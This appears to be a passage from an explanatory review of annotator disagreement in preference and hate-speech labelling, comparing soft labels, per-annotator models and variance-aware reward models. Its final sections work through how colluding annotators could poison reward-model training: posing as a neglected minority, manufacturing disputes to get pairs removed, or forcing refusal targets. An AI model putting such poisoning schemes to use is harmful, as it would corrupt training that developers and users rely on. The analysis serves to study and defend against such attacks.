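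This is good evidence that careless reading isn't the main cause, but it doesn't show that the annotators had different values, since two people can notice the same insult and understand the guidelines differently. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post aren't enough to separate real differences in threshold from noise. Highlights would also offer little protection against a cartel, whose members could easily mark plausible words.

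### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can avoid deciding who is wrong by preserving the disagreement. They can use soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. They can also train a separate model, or a separate output of one model, for each annotator or group. A reward model can predict both a response's average score and how much opinions of it vary.

Zhang and colleagues had some success with the last approach. Their models correctly identified the disputed pair 58% to 65% of the time, while ordinary reward models did so less than half the time. The two kinds of model predicted preferences with about the same accuracy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also trains reward models that predict both an average and a spread, using soft labels from several datasets.

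On HateXplain, preserving the disagreement changed the models' confidence more than their accuracy. A classifier trained on majority labels was right on 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of disputed ones. Training on soft labels made no significant difference. A model that averaged separate outputs for each of 106 annotators was right on 55% of disputed posts. But when it confused hateful posts with offensive ones, its average confidence was 50%, compared with 71% for the majority-label model.

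Muhumuza and colleagues describe this as a failure to recover accuracy. However, the test counted the majority label as correct, so a model that faithfully represented the dissenters would score lower. Averaging the separate outputs also combines opinions that training had kept apart.

Soft labels don't show how strongly people feel either. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, the label is the same as if everyone felt equally strongly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that a single model best serves people with different preferences by maximizing their average reward, and that finding this average requires information about the annotators. But if a rule gives stronger preferences more weight, annotators again have a reason to exaggerate.

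Every method that keeps minority votes also keeps attackers' votes. Suppose 90% of honest annotators prefer A, and a tenth of the workforce are colluders who always choose B. A majority vote among many annotators still picks A. With soft labels, the colluders reduce A's share from 90% to 81% and its fitted lead from 2.2 to 1.45. A stays ahead, but collecting more votes doesn't reverse the drop if colluders remain a tenth of the workforce.

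Training a separate model for each group could confine the damage from adversarial annotators to the group they join, if only that group's members use its model. The risk is greater when the developer merges the groups and protects whichever is worst off, because a bloc of adversarial annotators can then pose as a neglected minority. MaxMin-RLHF has the same weakness.

Attackers can also create disagreement on purpose. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing disputed pairs from training or handling them specially. If four random annotators label each pair and colluders make up 10% of a large pool, 34% of pairs will have at least one colluder among their annotators. If one strong dissent marks a pair as disputed, the colluders could get about a third of the comparisons they dislike removed. With only one label per pair, they could flip only a tenth of them. Colluders would have similar power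 if a developer wanted the model to refuse whenever any annotator thinks it should, because a single colluder could then make refusal the target response.
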